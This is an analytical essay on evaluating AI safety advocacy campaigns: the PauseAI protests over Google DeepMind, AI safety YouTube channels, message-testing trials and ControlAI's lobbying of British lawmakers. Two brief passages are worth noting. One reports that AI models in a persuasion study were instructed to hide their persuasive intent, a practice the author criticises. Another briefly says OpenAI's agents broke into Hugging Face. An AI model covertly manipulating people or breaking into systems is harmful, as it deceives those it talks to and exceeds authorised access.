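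A funder can't apply the 73 per cent to AI. OSHA had inspected the workplaces and could fine them, while PauseAI can only make accusations. A press release reached hundreds of similar workplaces, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. The finding about unions is more encouraging, because AI researchers are hard to replace and more than 1,200 employees have signed a petition on slowing development. A campaign that gives these employees something to use inside the company may achieve more than one aimed at customers.

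### Counting pledges

Animal-welfare groups have used shaming to win pledges from hundreds of companies, such as to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year. In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that these campaigns affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many companies will keep their pledges or how soon they would have changed without pressure. The estimate also doesn't measure how much better those years were for the chickens.

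Campaigners check the pledges with public trackers such as EggTrack, in which the charity Compassion in World Farming compiles what companies report about their progress. This method can't establish whether companies that report nothing have complied. Suppose 100 companies have reached their deadline, 60 have reported, and 50 of those have complied. The compliance rate is 83 per cent among companies that reported, but it could be from 50 to 90 per cent overall. A funder should use the whole range unless someone inspects the suppliers of the companies that did not report.

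### PauseAI and Google DeepMind

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about their models' risks, as Fortune (2025) recounted. They also agreed to explain whether governments and other outsiders helped test the models. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives the dates of what followed. Google published a first report on 16 April that did not mention outside testing, then added on 28 April that unnamed outsiders had tested the model. PauseAI called a protest for 30 June, and its British branch published the parliamentarians' letter on 29 August.

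Before the campaigners acted, Google had already supplied some of what was missing. Journalists were criticising the company by early April. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a summary of the model's testing updated on 9 May, promised that a detailed technical report would follow. A longer report seems to have appeared in late June, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). An evaluator who knew only that there was no report in March and a long one by July might credit the protest with something Google had announced seven weeks earlier.

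PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) made three demands of Google. The company should count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which government agencies and other outsiders tested the model, and when.

| Date | What Google did | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 August 2025 | Named three outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and admitted that the AI Security Institute got the model only after release | A journalist was asking |
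| 22 September 2025 | Updated its safety framework | It had last done so in February, so an update may have been due |
| November 2025 | Gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro and published a model card and a safety report | Press criticism, the institute's own requests, new European rules |
| 11 December 2025 | Announced a wider partnership with the institute and named outside testers of Gemini 3 | Government interest in the partnership |

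The August admission is the easiest to link to the campaign. In April, Google had not answered Fortune's direct questions about the institute. It did answer TIME for an article about the letter, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. Google was answering a journalist's questions, but TIME wrote the article because of the letter, so the letter very probably contributed.

The later changes met the demands only in part. Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three testers in December, but the Substack writer thezvi had complained that Google didn't name them when it reported on Gemini 3's safety. Naming testers without saying when they did their work is at most half of what the letter asked for. Publishing one report promptly also doesn't commit Google to a timetable.

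PauseAI UK has highlighted early access for the institute, which wasn't among the three demands. A campaign can deserve credit for a change it didn't ask for, and this one does address the complaint behind the letter. But campaigners who choose afterwards which events to count will nearly always find one they can present as a success.

European Union rules requiring companies to document their general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, four weeks before the letter. An evaluator could check whether the improvement lasted in later releases, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. By then, however, a California law also required large developers to publish safety information about new frontier models.

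### Too few companies to compare

PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group chose Google because it was nearby, although other companies had similar lapses. This helps an evaluator, because a company chosen for its location is less likely to have been about to change anyway.

The estimated effect depends on which company the evaluator compares with Google. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool in February 2025, as long as Google took to publish its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, before the letter came out, OpenAI published its GPT-5 report on the day of release. If Google also published on release day in November, the two companies improved equally and the letter's estimated effect on speed is zero. But xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, so the letter appears successful if the comparison is with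 xAI. Deep Research may also be a poor baseline, since OpenAI had published same-day reports for other launches.

Running more campaigns would add limited evidence, because there are few companies to target. Suppose there are six frontier companies, campaigners target three of them at random, and only those three improve. Even with this result, the clearest possible, if three companies were going to improve anyway, the campaigners would have picked those three by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. A one-in-20 chance only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, so any weaker result would be inconclusive.

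Deterrence makes the comparison even harder. If OpenAI behaves better because it saw what happened to Google, an evaluator who compares the two companies will underestimate the campaign's benefit. Johnson could avoid this problem because his comparison workplaces were near firms that had been less likely to get a press release, but the frontier companies all read the same news.

Public ratings cover every company on the same date. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asks experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. Google DeepMind's grade rose from C− in July 2025 to C in December, and the letter came between the two. OpenAI's grade also rose by one step, from C to C+, so the letter is not an obvious explanation. Small changes in a grade can also come from new criteria or different graders. An evaluator should use the answers behind the grade, such as whether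 a company has published a whistleblowing policy, and record when each one changed.

### Looking better without being better

Governments often respond to shaming by making the easier changes. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and counted criticism from Amnesty International, two news magazines and the UN Commission on Human Rights. Governments often improved political rights after being shamed, for instance by holding elections. Killings, torture and other political terror usually continued and sometimes increased. Nigeria's military ruler Sani Abacha held local elections after worldwide criticism while his forces terrorised voters.

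Hafner-Burton suggests this happens because some leaders can pass a law more easily than they can control the police, while others make small reforms to relieve the pressure and offset them with violence. She also cautions that the violence might have been worse without the criticism. Later researchers showed that a correlation like this can't by itself prove that governments were trading one abuse for another. Critics also choose their targets, and a country that is getting worse will attract more criticism.

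An AI company can publish a document more easily than it can delay a model, so a campaign is likely to get the document. The company's statements can also mislead even when they are true. Google told Nolan that its safety checks included testing by the AI Security Institute, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". A reader could easily have taken this to mean testing before release. OSHA's inspectors could check whether a factory had installed a guardrail, but campaigners mostly depend on what AI companies choose to tell them.

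Shaming can also lead companies to disclose less. If campaigners criticize a thin safety report more harshly than a missing one, publishing nothing becomes the safer choice. An evaluator can check for this by comparing how many questions each company answers from year to year, including companies the campaign did not target.

The target may also become more hostile. The political scientist Rochelle Terman told UChicago News that shaming a government often provokes resistance and makes its human rights practices worse. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports that criticism from human rights groups works better when domestic groups are active and other governments also apply pressure. Little public evidence suggests that PauseAI's campaign made Hassabis more hostile. In July 2026 he proposed an American-led watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models, according to Axios'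 *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He might still have become less willing to meet campaigners, but only they and his staff would know.

### Naming individual employees

Some activists would go further and shame the people who work at AI companies. In principle, this could make a researcher resign, deter applicants or start arguments inside the company. But a company can usually replace a junior engineer, so one resignation delays its work only until the post is filled. A chief executive is different because he can grant the demand himself. PauseAI UK addressed its letter to Hassabis by name but criticised decisions of the company he runs.

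There seems to be no study of whether shaming AI employees changes what they or their employers do. The closest good evidence is about unpaid tax. The economists Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano sent letters to more than 34,000 Americans who owed tax, and randomly varied how much the letters stressed that others could see the debt. Stressing this more led more people to pay if they owed less than $2,500, but had no significant effect on people who owed more. This suggests that shame works when people lose little by complying, whereas an AI employee who quits may lose a well-paid job they believe in.

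The harms are easier to foresee. Strangers may harass or threaten someone whose name and photograph are on a leaflet, and campaigners may name the wrong person. An attack on an employee would also do the political damage discussed earlier. Even without violence, naming employees could alienate the campaign's best allies. The employees who signed the July petition, leaked information or joined the March protest had all worked at the companies the campaigners criticise. If naming 50 employees persuaded one to resign but stopped two others from speaking out, the campaign would probably be worse off. Given those risks and the lack of evidence for a benefit, a funder has good reason to refuse to pay for naming employees.

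### Scoring demands and compliance

A funder can get a rough but usable measure by requiring campaigners to list their demands before they start. Each demand needs a deadline and a description of what would count as meeting it, for example "on the day of release, the company publishes a report naming every outside tester and the dates of testing". The funder then pays someone outside the campaign to score every frontier company on the same demands, including companies the campaign didn't target. The scorer gives no points for a promise, half a point for partial compliance and one point for full compliance, and records the date and the evidence. A second person should score some of the documents independently, with company names removed where possible.

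Suppose a targeted company goes from 1 point out of 5 to 3, while four other companies go from an average of 1.5 to 2.5. The target improved by 2 points and the others by 1, so the estimated effect of the campaign is 1 point. This estimate is too low if the campaign also frightened the others into improving, and too high if the campaigners picked a company that was about to improve anyway.

Campaigners can remove the second problem by choosing targets at random. A group that is equally willing to target three companies could draw lots to pick the first, campaign for six months, and then move on to the next. Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but pooling results from several groups that use the same scoring rules would gradually improve the estimate. The scorer should also check each company again at its next major release, since a company that complies while journalists are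 watching may stop when they lose interest.

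## What does outreach to the public change, and at what cost?

A single video can reach more people than a year of marches, and YouTube counts every view, so videos should be among the easiest kinds of campaigning to evaluate. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to evaluate channels that explain the dangers of AI. They wanted a common unit for comparing projects, much as health charities compare the cost of an extra year of healthy life.

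### The price of a minute's attention

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

Dividing the total by the cost of the videos, including the value of unpaid work, gives a channel's score.

Views, length and share watched give the total minutes watched. Audience quality, fidelity and alignment are judgements. Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world and usually between 1 and 10 for a channel, though it might be a billion if the only viewer were the American president. Fidelity is how well a minute gets its message across, compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the donor wants viewers to hear. A donor who mainly wants people to take up careers in AI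 safety might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause.

*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence, had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people watched about 4.6 million minutes. If it cost $20,000, the size of a prize it won, that is 228 minutes per dollar. A donor who rated the audience 4, the fidelity 0.5 and the alignment 0.8 would multiply by their product, 1.6, and get 365 weighted minutes per dollar. The share watched, the cost and the donor's ratings are assumed rather than measured.

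Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimated that a 15-second YouTube advert costs about 3 cents per view, or 8 minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advert also provides about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 after tripling for the quality of an American audience. So a good channel appears to be roughly 20 to 40 times as cost-effective as YouTube advertising.

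Part of that gap comes from the multipliers, which aren't applied to the figure for YouTube adverts. If a channel's multipliers come to 2.4, then 200 quality-adjusted minutes are 83 real minutes. That is still about ten times the figure for the advert, and people who choose a video probably pay more attention than people waiting for an advert to end. But all these figures are averages, not marginal effects, as Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge.

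### What the creators' corrections changed

Michaël Trazzi, the organiser of Stop the AI Race, also posts interview clips on TikTok, and his channel scored 18. He replied that the estimate of his viewing minutes was too low by a factor of about ten, and that his work had cost $8,000, not $24,000. With his numbers, the score was 389.

Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but refused to lower his cost estimate. Trazzi had counted only the four weeks that a grant covered, while Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks of work at $2,000 a week, or $26,000. He argued that creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. He is right, since a donor will eventually have to pay for the time. Combining Trazzi's figure for minutes with Abramovitch's cost estimate gives a score of about 120.

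The multipliers were just as contentious. The original ranking gave Trazzi's TikTok clips a combined quality of 0.1. Trazzi thought 1.0 was fair, even after halving his own fidelity rating in response to another reader's objection. Miles calculated that the ranking had left out most of his viewing time, which was on another channel, and overstated his funding, making his cost-effectiveness 12 to 15 times too low. Chen replied that the cost figure was meant to include Miles's unpaid years, which would explain some of the difference.

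These corrections are nearly as large as the channels' supposed advantage over adverts. The choice of unit matters as much. When another reader, Michael Dickens, ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 and Miles had 7. Nobody had data to settle how much the value of each extra minute falls as someone keeps watching. Dickens suspects that the hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thinks the decline is mild, and would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes.

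### Minutes or emails

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) argued that minutes watched are the wrong unit if the aim is to get people to act. His main example is a video by the channel Siliconversations, which urged viewers to email their representatives using a tool built by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations, a channel with much more expensive videos, got 1.4 million views but, as far as Trazzi could learn, many fewer emails. He thinks the first video did better because it was about sending the email, while most videos discuss AI risk in general and put a link underneath.

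Abramovitch had already agreed that donors really want to buy things like career changes, protests and letters to the government. He uses minutes as a stand-in for the engagement that leads to them, and doubts that anyone acts because of a video shorter than a minute. He says people often take one to three years to make a big career change, so counting emails in the following week would miss it, and Trazzi concedes that point. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. If they were the only ones, and the videos cost between $300,000 and $1 million, each career cost $100,000 to $330,000. There may be many more, but nobody has looked for them systematically.

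A funder should count actions when a video asks for one, because the Siliconversations video could have had the same viewing minutes if nobody had acted on it. To measure slower effects, organisations that train or advise people could ask every applicant what first interested them in AI safety. Neither count is counterfactual by itself. Some people who sent emails would have found ControlAI's tool anyway, and Trazzi's impression is that people who watch one AI safety channel tend to subscribe to all of them, so several channels may claim the same recruit.

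### Which messages move people

Randomised trials can compare messages before a campaign spends money on spreading them. A Social Change Lab trial published in March 2026 tested messages about 11 harms from AI on 3,467 British adults. After participants read about a harm, the lab asked how willing they were to act and gave them a real petition for AI regulation to sign. On the lab's index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did.

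Over a quarter of the participants signed the petition, but some would have signed without reading anything, so that share doesn't measure the effect of the messages. The index ranks the harms by stated willingness, and the trial was probably too small to rank them by signatures as well. If each person read about one harm, each harm had about 315 readers. By the power formula used earlier, signature rates for two harms would then have to differ by about 10 percentage points for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

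Trippenbach and colleagues also found that messages about extinction did worst, but they used a different design. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, chosen at random from 18, and asked which was most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Forcing people to choose separates messages that would all get high marks on a rating scale. But some message must come last even if all 18 work, and the test didn't ask anyone to act. In the researchers' focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with political action.

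People are also poor judges of what will move them. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, worked with Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial that reached over 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had said gentle, polite messages would motivate them. But on Facebook, urgent messages that told people what to do, with pictures of nearby floods, got more engagement. This is a good reason to distrust rankings based on which messages people say are compelling, including the low ranking of extinction.

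Some critics also argue that extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI is already doing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation, which concerned them more throughout. Neuroscience News summarises the results in *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. The experiments are good evidence that the warnings don't reduce concern about immediate harms, but they don't show whether campaigns compete for volunteers or for time in Parliament.

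Vivid stories can raise concern further. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a test on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which stories about individual victims raised concern more than statistics did. But more concern may not bring more support for policy. Engagious, a consultancy, reports in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) that American respondents backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives.

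### From agreeing to signing

Most of these tests of messages about AI measured what people thought or said, not what they did. A later Social Change Lab trial about the right to protest, *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), measured attitudes, stated willingness to act, and action. Around 3,500 British adults read one of five messages or an unrelated text. All five messages improved attitudes, and three made people say they were more willing to act. Only one, which described protests that had worked, led more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, an increase of 2 percentage points. A different message, about companies using the courts against protesters, improved attitudes most.

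That rise of 2 points could be partly luck, because there were five messages to compare and perhaps 580 people per message. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade most of them to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear weapons, child poverty or the welfare of pigs. The control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate page and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

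The persuasive chats had large effects on real signatures, raising the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

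Those correlations are less conclusive than they look because they rest on 15 and eight data points, and both are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. The results for one strategy, filling the conversation with facts about the issue, are more convincing. In the first experiment, models using this strategy shifted support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other approaches, but raised signatures by about the same amount (12 percentage points against 13). In the second experiment, the strategy was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for signatures, which it raised by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a model free to combine all the strategies.

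The explanation seems to be that the two effects happened to different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. Dickens suggested scoring videos with less credit for views by a channel's existing subscribers. This makes sense if the goal is to change minds, but if the goal is emails to MPs, the subscribers may be the most valuable viewers.

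None of the petitions was about AI safety, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, who therefore stayed in conversations that most of the public would have closed. Signing was also quick, and it takes far more to get someone to a march in December. A campaign shouldn't copy the method, because the models had instructions to hide that they were trying to persuade people, and an AI safety group caught doing that would deserve the bad press.

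### How long a changed mind lasts

In a 2006 experiment, Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011) randomly varied when and where about $2 million of television adverts ran for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas. They found that the adverts raised Perry's support considerably, but that the effect was gone within a week or two.

The effects of conversations seem to last longer. Some of the researchers who ran the petition experiments had earlier tested how well AI models change political opinions (*Science*, 2025). About 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later. If it kept fading at that rate, less than 1 per cent would remain after six months, but the rate may not hold. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had an AI model argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell by about a fifth and hadn't recovered two months later. Perhaps a detailed rebuttal of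 something false is harder to forget than a reason to prefer one policy.

Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how fast the effect of an AI safety video fades. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI in newspapers, addressed persistence in a reply to Abramovitch and Chen. He wrote that 22 per cent of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing its articles and videos, and he called this rate "persistent". He estimated that about 1.8 million people had changed their minds in total. That estimate relies mostly on newspaper circulation, which he admits may be too high, and it assumes that someone leafing through a newspaper reads an article as carefully as someone answering a survey about it.

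Repeated exposure might make up for fading effects. Trazzi says he absorbed the main ideas of *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, only after an interview, the text itself, two videos and hours of editing clips. It is unknown whether small effects on the public add up in the same way. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British trial in which 2,573 people read one article about a protest and 649 did not. The researchers found weak effects, which they compare to raindrops that might form a river or might dry up before forming even a puddle.

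An email in an MP's inbox doesn't fade the way a change of opinion can, which is another reason to prefer counting actions. If a campaign wants to change opinions, it should do so shortly before the decision it hopes to influence. A video published a year before a vote will mostly help through the people who subscribe and keep watching.

### What one more email costs

A donor can use the cost of a view to work out the cost of an additional email, meaning one that nobody would have sent without the video. The table shows this calculation for the Siliconversations video and the Rational Animations collaboration.

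| Step | Siliconversations | Rational Animations | Measured or guessed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per view | 12.5 cents | 20 cents | Guessed |
| Emails per view | 2.5% | Under 0.14% | Measured for the first, a loose upper limit for the second |
| Cost per email | $5 | Over $140 | Calculated |
| Share of emails that are additional | 50% | 50% | Guessed |
| Cost per additional email | $10 | Over $280 | Calculated |

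The cost per view of the Siliconversations video assumes that it cost $10,000, which is a guess, and got 80,000 views. Chen puts the usual cost of an AI safety video at $10,000 to $20,000, but a small channel might spend much less. The 20 cents per view for Rational Animations comes from Dickens's calculation that the whole channel got about five views per dollar, so this video may have cost more or less. If Trazzi is right that the Rational Animations video produced fewer emails than the Siliconversations video, its email rate was below 2,000 in 1.4 million views, or 0.14 per cent.

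The share of emails that were additional is the least reliable number in the calculation. Many of Siliconversations' viewers may already have been keen to act and would have written to their representatives that month anyway. If only a tenth of the emails were additional, each additional email cost $50. The calculation also counts only emails as a benefit of the Rational Animations video, though some of its 1.4 million views may have come from people new to the subject.

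For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues had a control group, so they could measure additional signatures directly. They paid participants about £12 an hour. If a session took 15 minutes, which is a guess, each participant cost £3. Dividing that by the measured rises of 19.7 and 12.8 percentage points gives £15 to £23 per additional signature. This suggests that $10 for an additional email isn't absurdly low, although a campaign wouldn't pay people to listen to its arguments as the study did.

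Organisers could measure the guessed share, instead of guessing it, by using their own mailing lists. PauseAI gained tens of thousands of sign-ups in September 2026. It could send a random half of them a video and a request to email their MP, send the other half the same message a month later, and ask ControlAI to count the emails from each half in the meantime. If 1 per cent would write anyway and 2 per cent write after the request, about 2,300 people in each half would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This would cost almost nothing, whereas Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 for recruiting participants, out of $52,750 for the whole project, when it sought funding for its AI message tests on Manifund, a website for charitable grants.

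The result would apply to people who had already joined, not to strangers on YouTube. The group could test the video's effect on strangers by advertising it in randomly chosen towns and comparing the number of emails from those towns with the number from other towns, though it would need many towns. If the group also surveyed both halves of the mailing list just before the second half got its request, it could see how much of any change in opinion had lasted the month.

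## How should outreach to lawmakers be judged?

Campaigners who talk directly to lawmakers don't have to move public opinion first, and their work produces signatures, speeches, amendments and other things an evaluator can count. ControlAI's British campaign is a well-documented example. In December 2024 its staff began contacting politicians they had never met, offering to brief them on superintelligence and then asking them to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed.

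*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares this record with eight other British campaigns. They conclude that funding ControlAI's outreach is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

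### From a statement to a bill

Politicians had used the campaign's arguments in Parliament by early 2026. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January. On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment he had drafted with ControlAI's help to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, NC12, would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

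The amendment got no further in the House of Commons. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs debated it on 16 June alongside dozens of other proposals. One of these would have sent data on incidents involving AI to the AI Security Institute, like the clause PauseAI UK wanted. According to Valerie Vaz MP's summary of the day (2026), the House voted on only three opposition or backbench proposals, which included neither the amendment nor this similar proposal. All three lost, the closest by 84 votes, so NC12 would probably have lost too. The bill then went to the Lords.

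ControlAI next drafted a full bill to ban the development of superintelligence, which Sobel introduced as a backbencher on 8 September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that backbenchers' bills very rarely become law, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often use them to raise awareness. The September letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister for a ban supported this bill. Its signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Stan reported that the bill's second reading was set for 13 November.

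The government refused to support a ban, but it was exploring narrower measures on risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). This may turn out to be the campaign's most important result, though ministers had other reasons to consider such measures. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI law that month, citing gaps in existing regulation (*UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, The News International, 2026).

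ControlAI had set itself a higher standard. In a summary of its results, Andrea (2026) wrote that 2026 would be the year to turn momentum in Britain into "concrete policy change". A funder who checked that prediction after the Commons finished with the cyber bill would have had to mark it as unfulfilled. The funder should also record that the subject went from almost no parliamentary support in 2024 to having its own bill within two years.

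### Thirty-one signatures per staff member

The comparison's main measure is signatures per advocacy worker per year. ControlAI collected 125 signatures in 16 months, or about 94 a year. About three of its staff worked on briefing British politicians, so the rate was about 31 signatures per worker per year.

However, only 93 of the 125 signatories sit in Westminster. The other 32 belong to the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, while most of the other campaigns counted only MPs or members of the two Houses. Counting only the 93 Westminster signatures gives a rate of 23. The table repeats the calculation for the campaigns that sought support from national politicians, using the comparison's staff estimates.

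| Campaign | Politicians | Period | Per year | Advocacy staff | Per staff member per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI, all signatories | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
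| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Big Ask, whole campaign | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Big Ask, until the government agreed to a bill | 412 | 18 months | 275 | 10–20 | 14–27 |
| Conservative Environment Network, at its peak | 130 | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI did well, but the table doesn't show that it was clearly the most efficient. Zero Hour's range includes both of ControlAI's figures, and the People's Pledge and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group could have matched its Westminster rate. The Big Ask had all 412 signatures within 18 months, so spreading them over three and a half years makes the campaign look much slower than it was. The last two organisations kept working for decades with no deadline for collecting names, so a yearly rate is a weak measure of their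 efficiency.

It is also hard to decide which staff to count. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees in this period, and some employees outside the advocacy team ran the media work and email tools that made politicians more likely to have heard of the issue. Counting everyone gives 6 to 10 signatures per employee, which is too low because some employees worked on other countries.

The two remaining campaigns are even harder to compare. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters. According to lgonza and the co-author, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign reached 6.8 per cent of councillors, while ControlAI reached 8.9 per cent of parliamentarians. But ControlAI's 125 signatories are 8.9 per cent of about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of the two Houses of Parliament alone, and 32 of those signatories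 are from elsewhere. Without them, ControlAI's share is 6.6 per cent.

All eight campaigns were "well known and relatively successful", which makes them harder for ControlAI to beat than average campaigns would be. It also makes the comparison useless for estimating how often signatures lead to a law. Two of the eight, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, contributed to major changes, but a funder who treated two in eight as a base rate would leave out every campaign that collected signatures and was forgotten. To estimate the rate, an evaluator could take a random sample of parliamentary petitions and pledges from, say, 2010 and follow each one for ten years.

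### What the signers agreed to

A signature counts for more when it is harder to give. MPs in the Big Ask signed an early day motion, which commits them to very little, and members of the Conservative Environment Network only had to accept some broad principles. Zero Hour asked politicians to back a specific bill. The comparison rates ControlAI's request "high" because signing meant taking a public position on a strange and technical subject.

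The wording was milder than that rating suggests. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company leaders have called for action on the risk of extinction, so on that point a signer only has to agree that they did. It also makes the strong claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". But the policy it asks for is that Britain keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, and a Labour MP risks little by asking that of a Labour government.

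The September letter asked for much more, since the government opposed a ban. If all of its roughly 70 signatories had been among the 93 who had signed at Westminster by May, three-quarters of the original group would have accepted the harder request. But some were probably new, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened in between. An evaluator could find the real figure in an afternoon by comparing the two lists of names.

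Support can also disappear at an election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 general election. ControlAI's signatories come from several parties, which gives it some protection against such losses.

Most of the signatories are backbenchers or peers, who can put pressure on ministers but can't decide policy. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, AI companies and their supporters had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. As lgonza and the co-author point out, the two sides were targeting different people, and the records omit meetings with ordinary MPs. Even so, a funder should want to know how many signatories have since raised the issue with a minister, and ControlAI could find out by asking them.

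### Would they have acted anyway?

Of the politicians who met ControlAI and had not already supported its campaign, about 48.5 per cent signed after the meeting. This is a high rate, but politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more interested in it than those who ignore the email. ControlAI held just over 160 meetings. If each had been with a different uncommitted politician, the meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 would have come some other way.

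Constituents' emails account for only a few of these signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which by its estimate brought in 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At $10 for each additional email, the rough figure calculated earlier for one YouTube video, each signature would cost $10,000 to $20,000. If an adviser cost $100,000 a year and won 23 to 31 signatures through briefings, each would cost about $3,200 to $4,300. Briefings therefore look several times cheaper, although the salary is invented and neither figure allows for politicians who were already sympathetic.

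ControlAI's outreach to lawmakers should be judged by whether those who signed its statement would have spoken, voted or lobbied ministers without the campaign. Counting signatures doesn't measure this, since hardly anyone would have signed the statement if ControlAI hadn't written it. In a Lords speech on 8 January, one member asked the government to recognise the extinction threat, keep superintelligence from being developed in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These match ControlAI's positions almost exactly. But the speaker also mentioned a lifelong interest in the subject, going back to a book about computers and an earlier speech made as a hereditary peer in their twenties. ControlAI therefore didn't create the speaker's concern, though it may have sharpened their demands.

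Other campaigners could also claim credit for influencing some of the same politicians. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed secured the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), which took place in the month when PauseAI UK says it drafted speeches for MPs. Three months later he co-sponsored NC12. PauseAI UK and other campaigners could each count him as a success, though he may have acted mainly on his own views.

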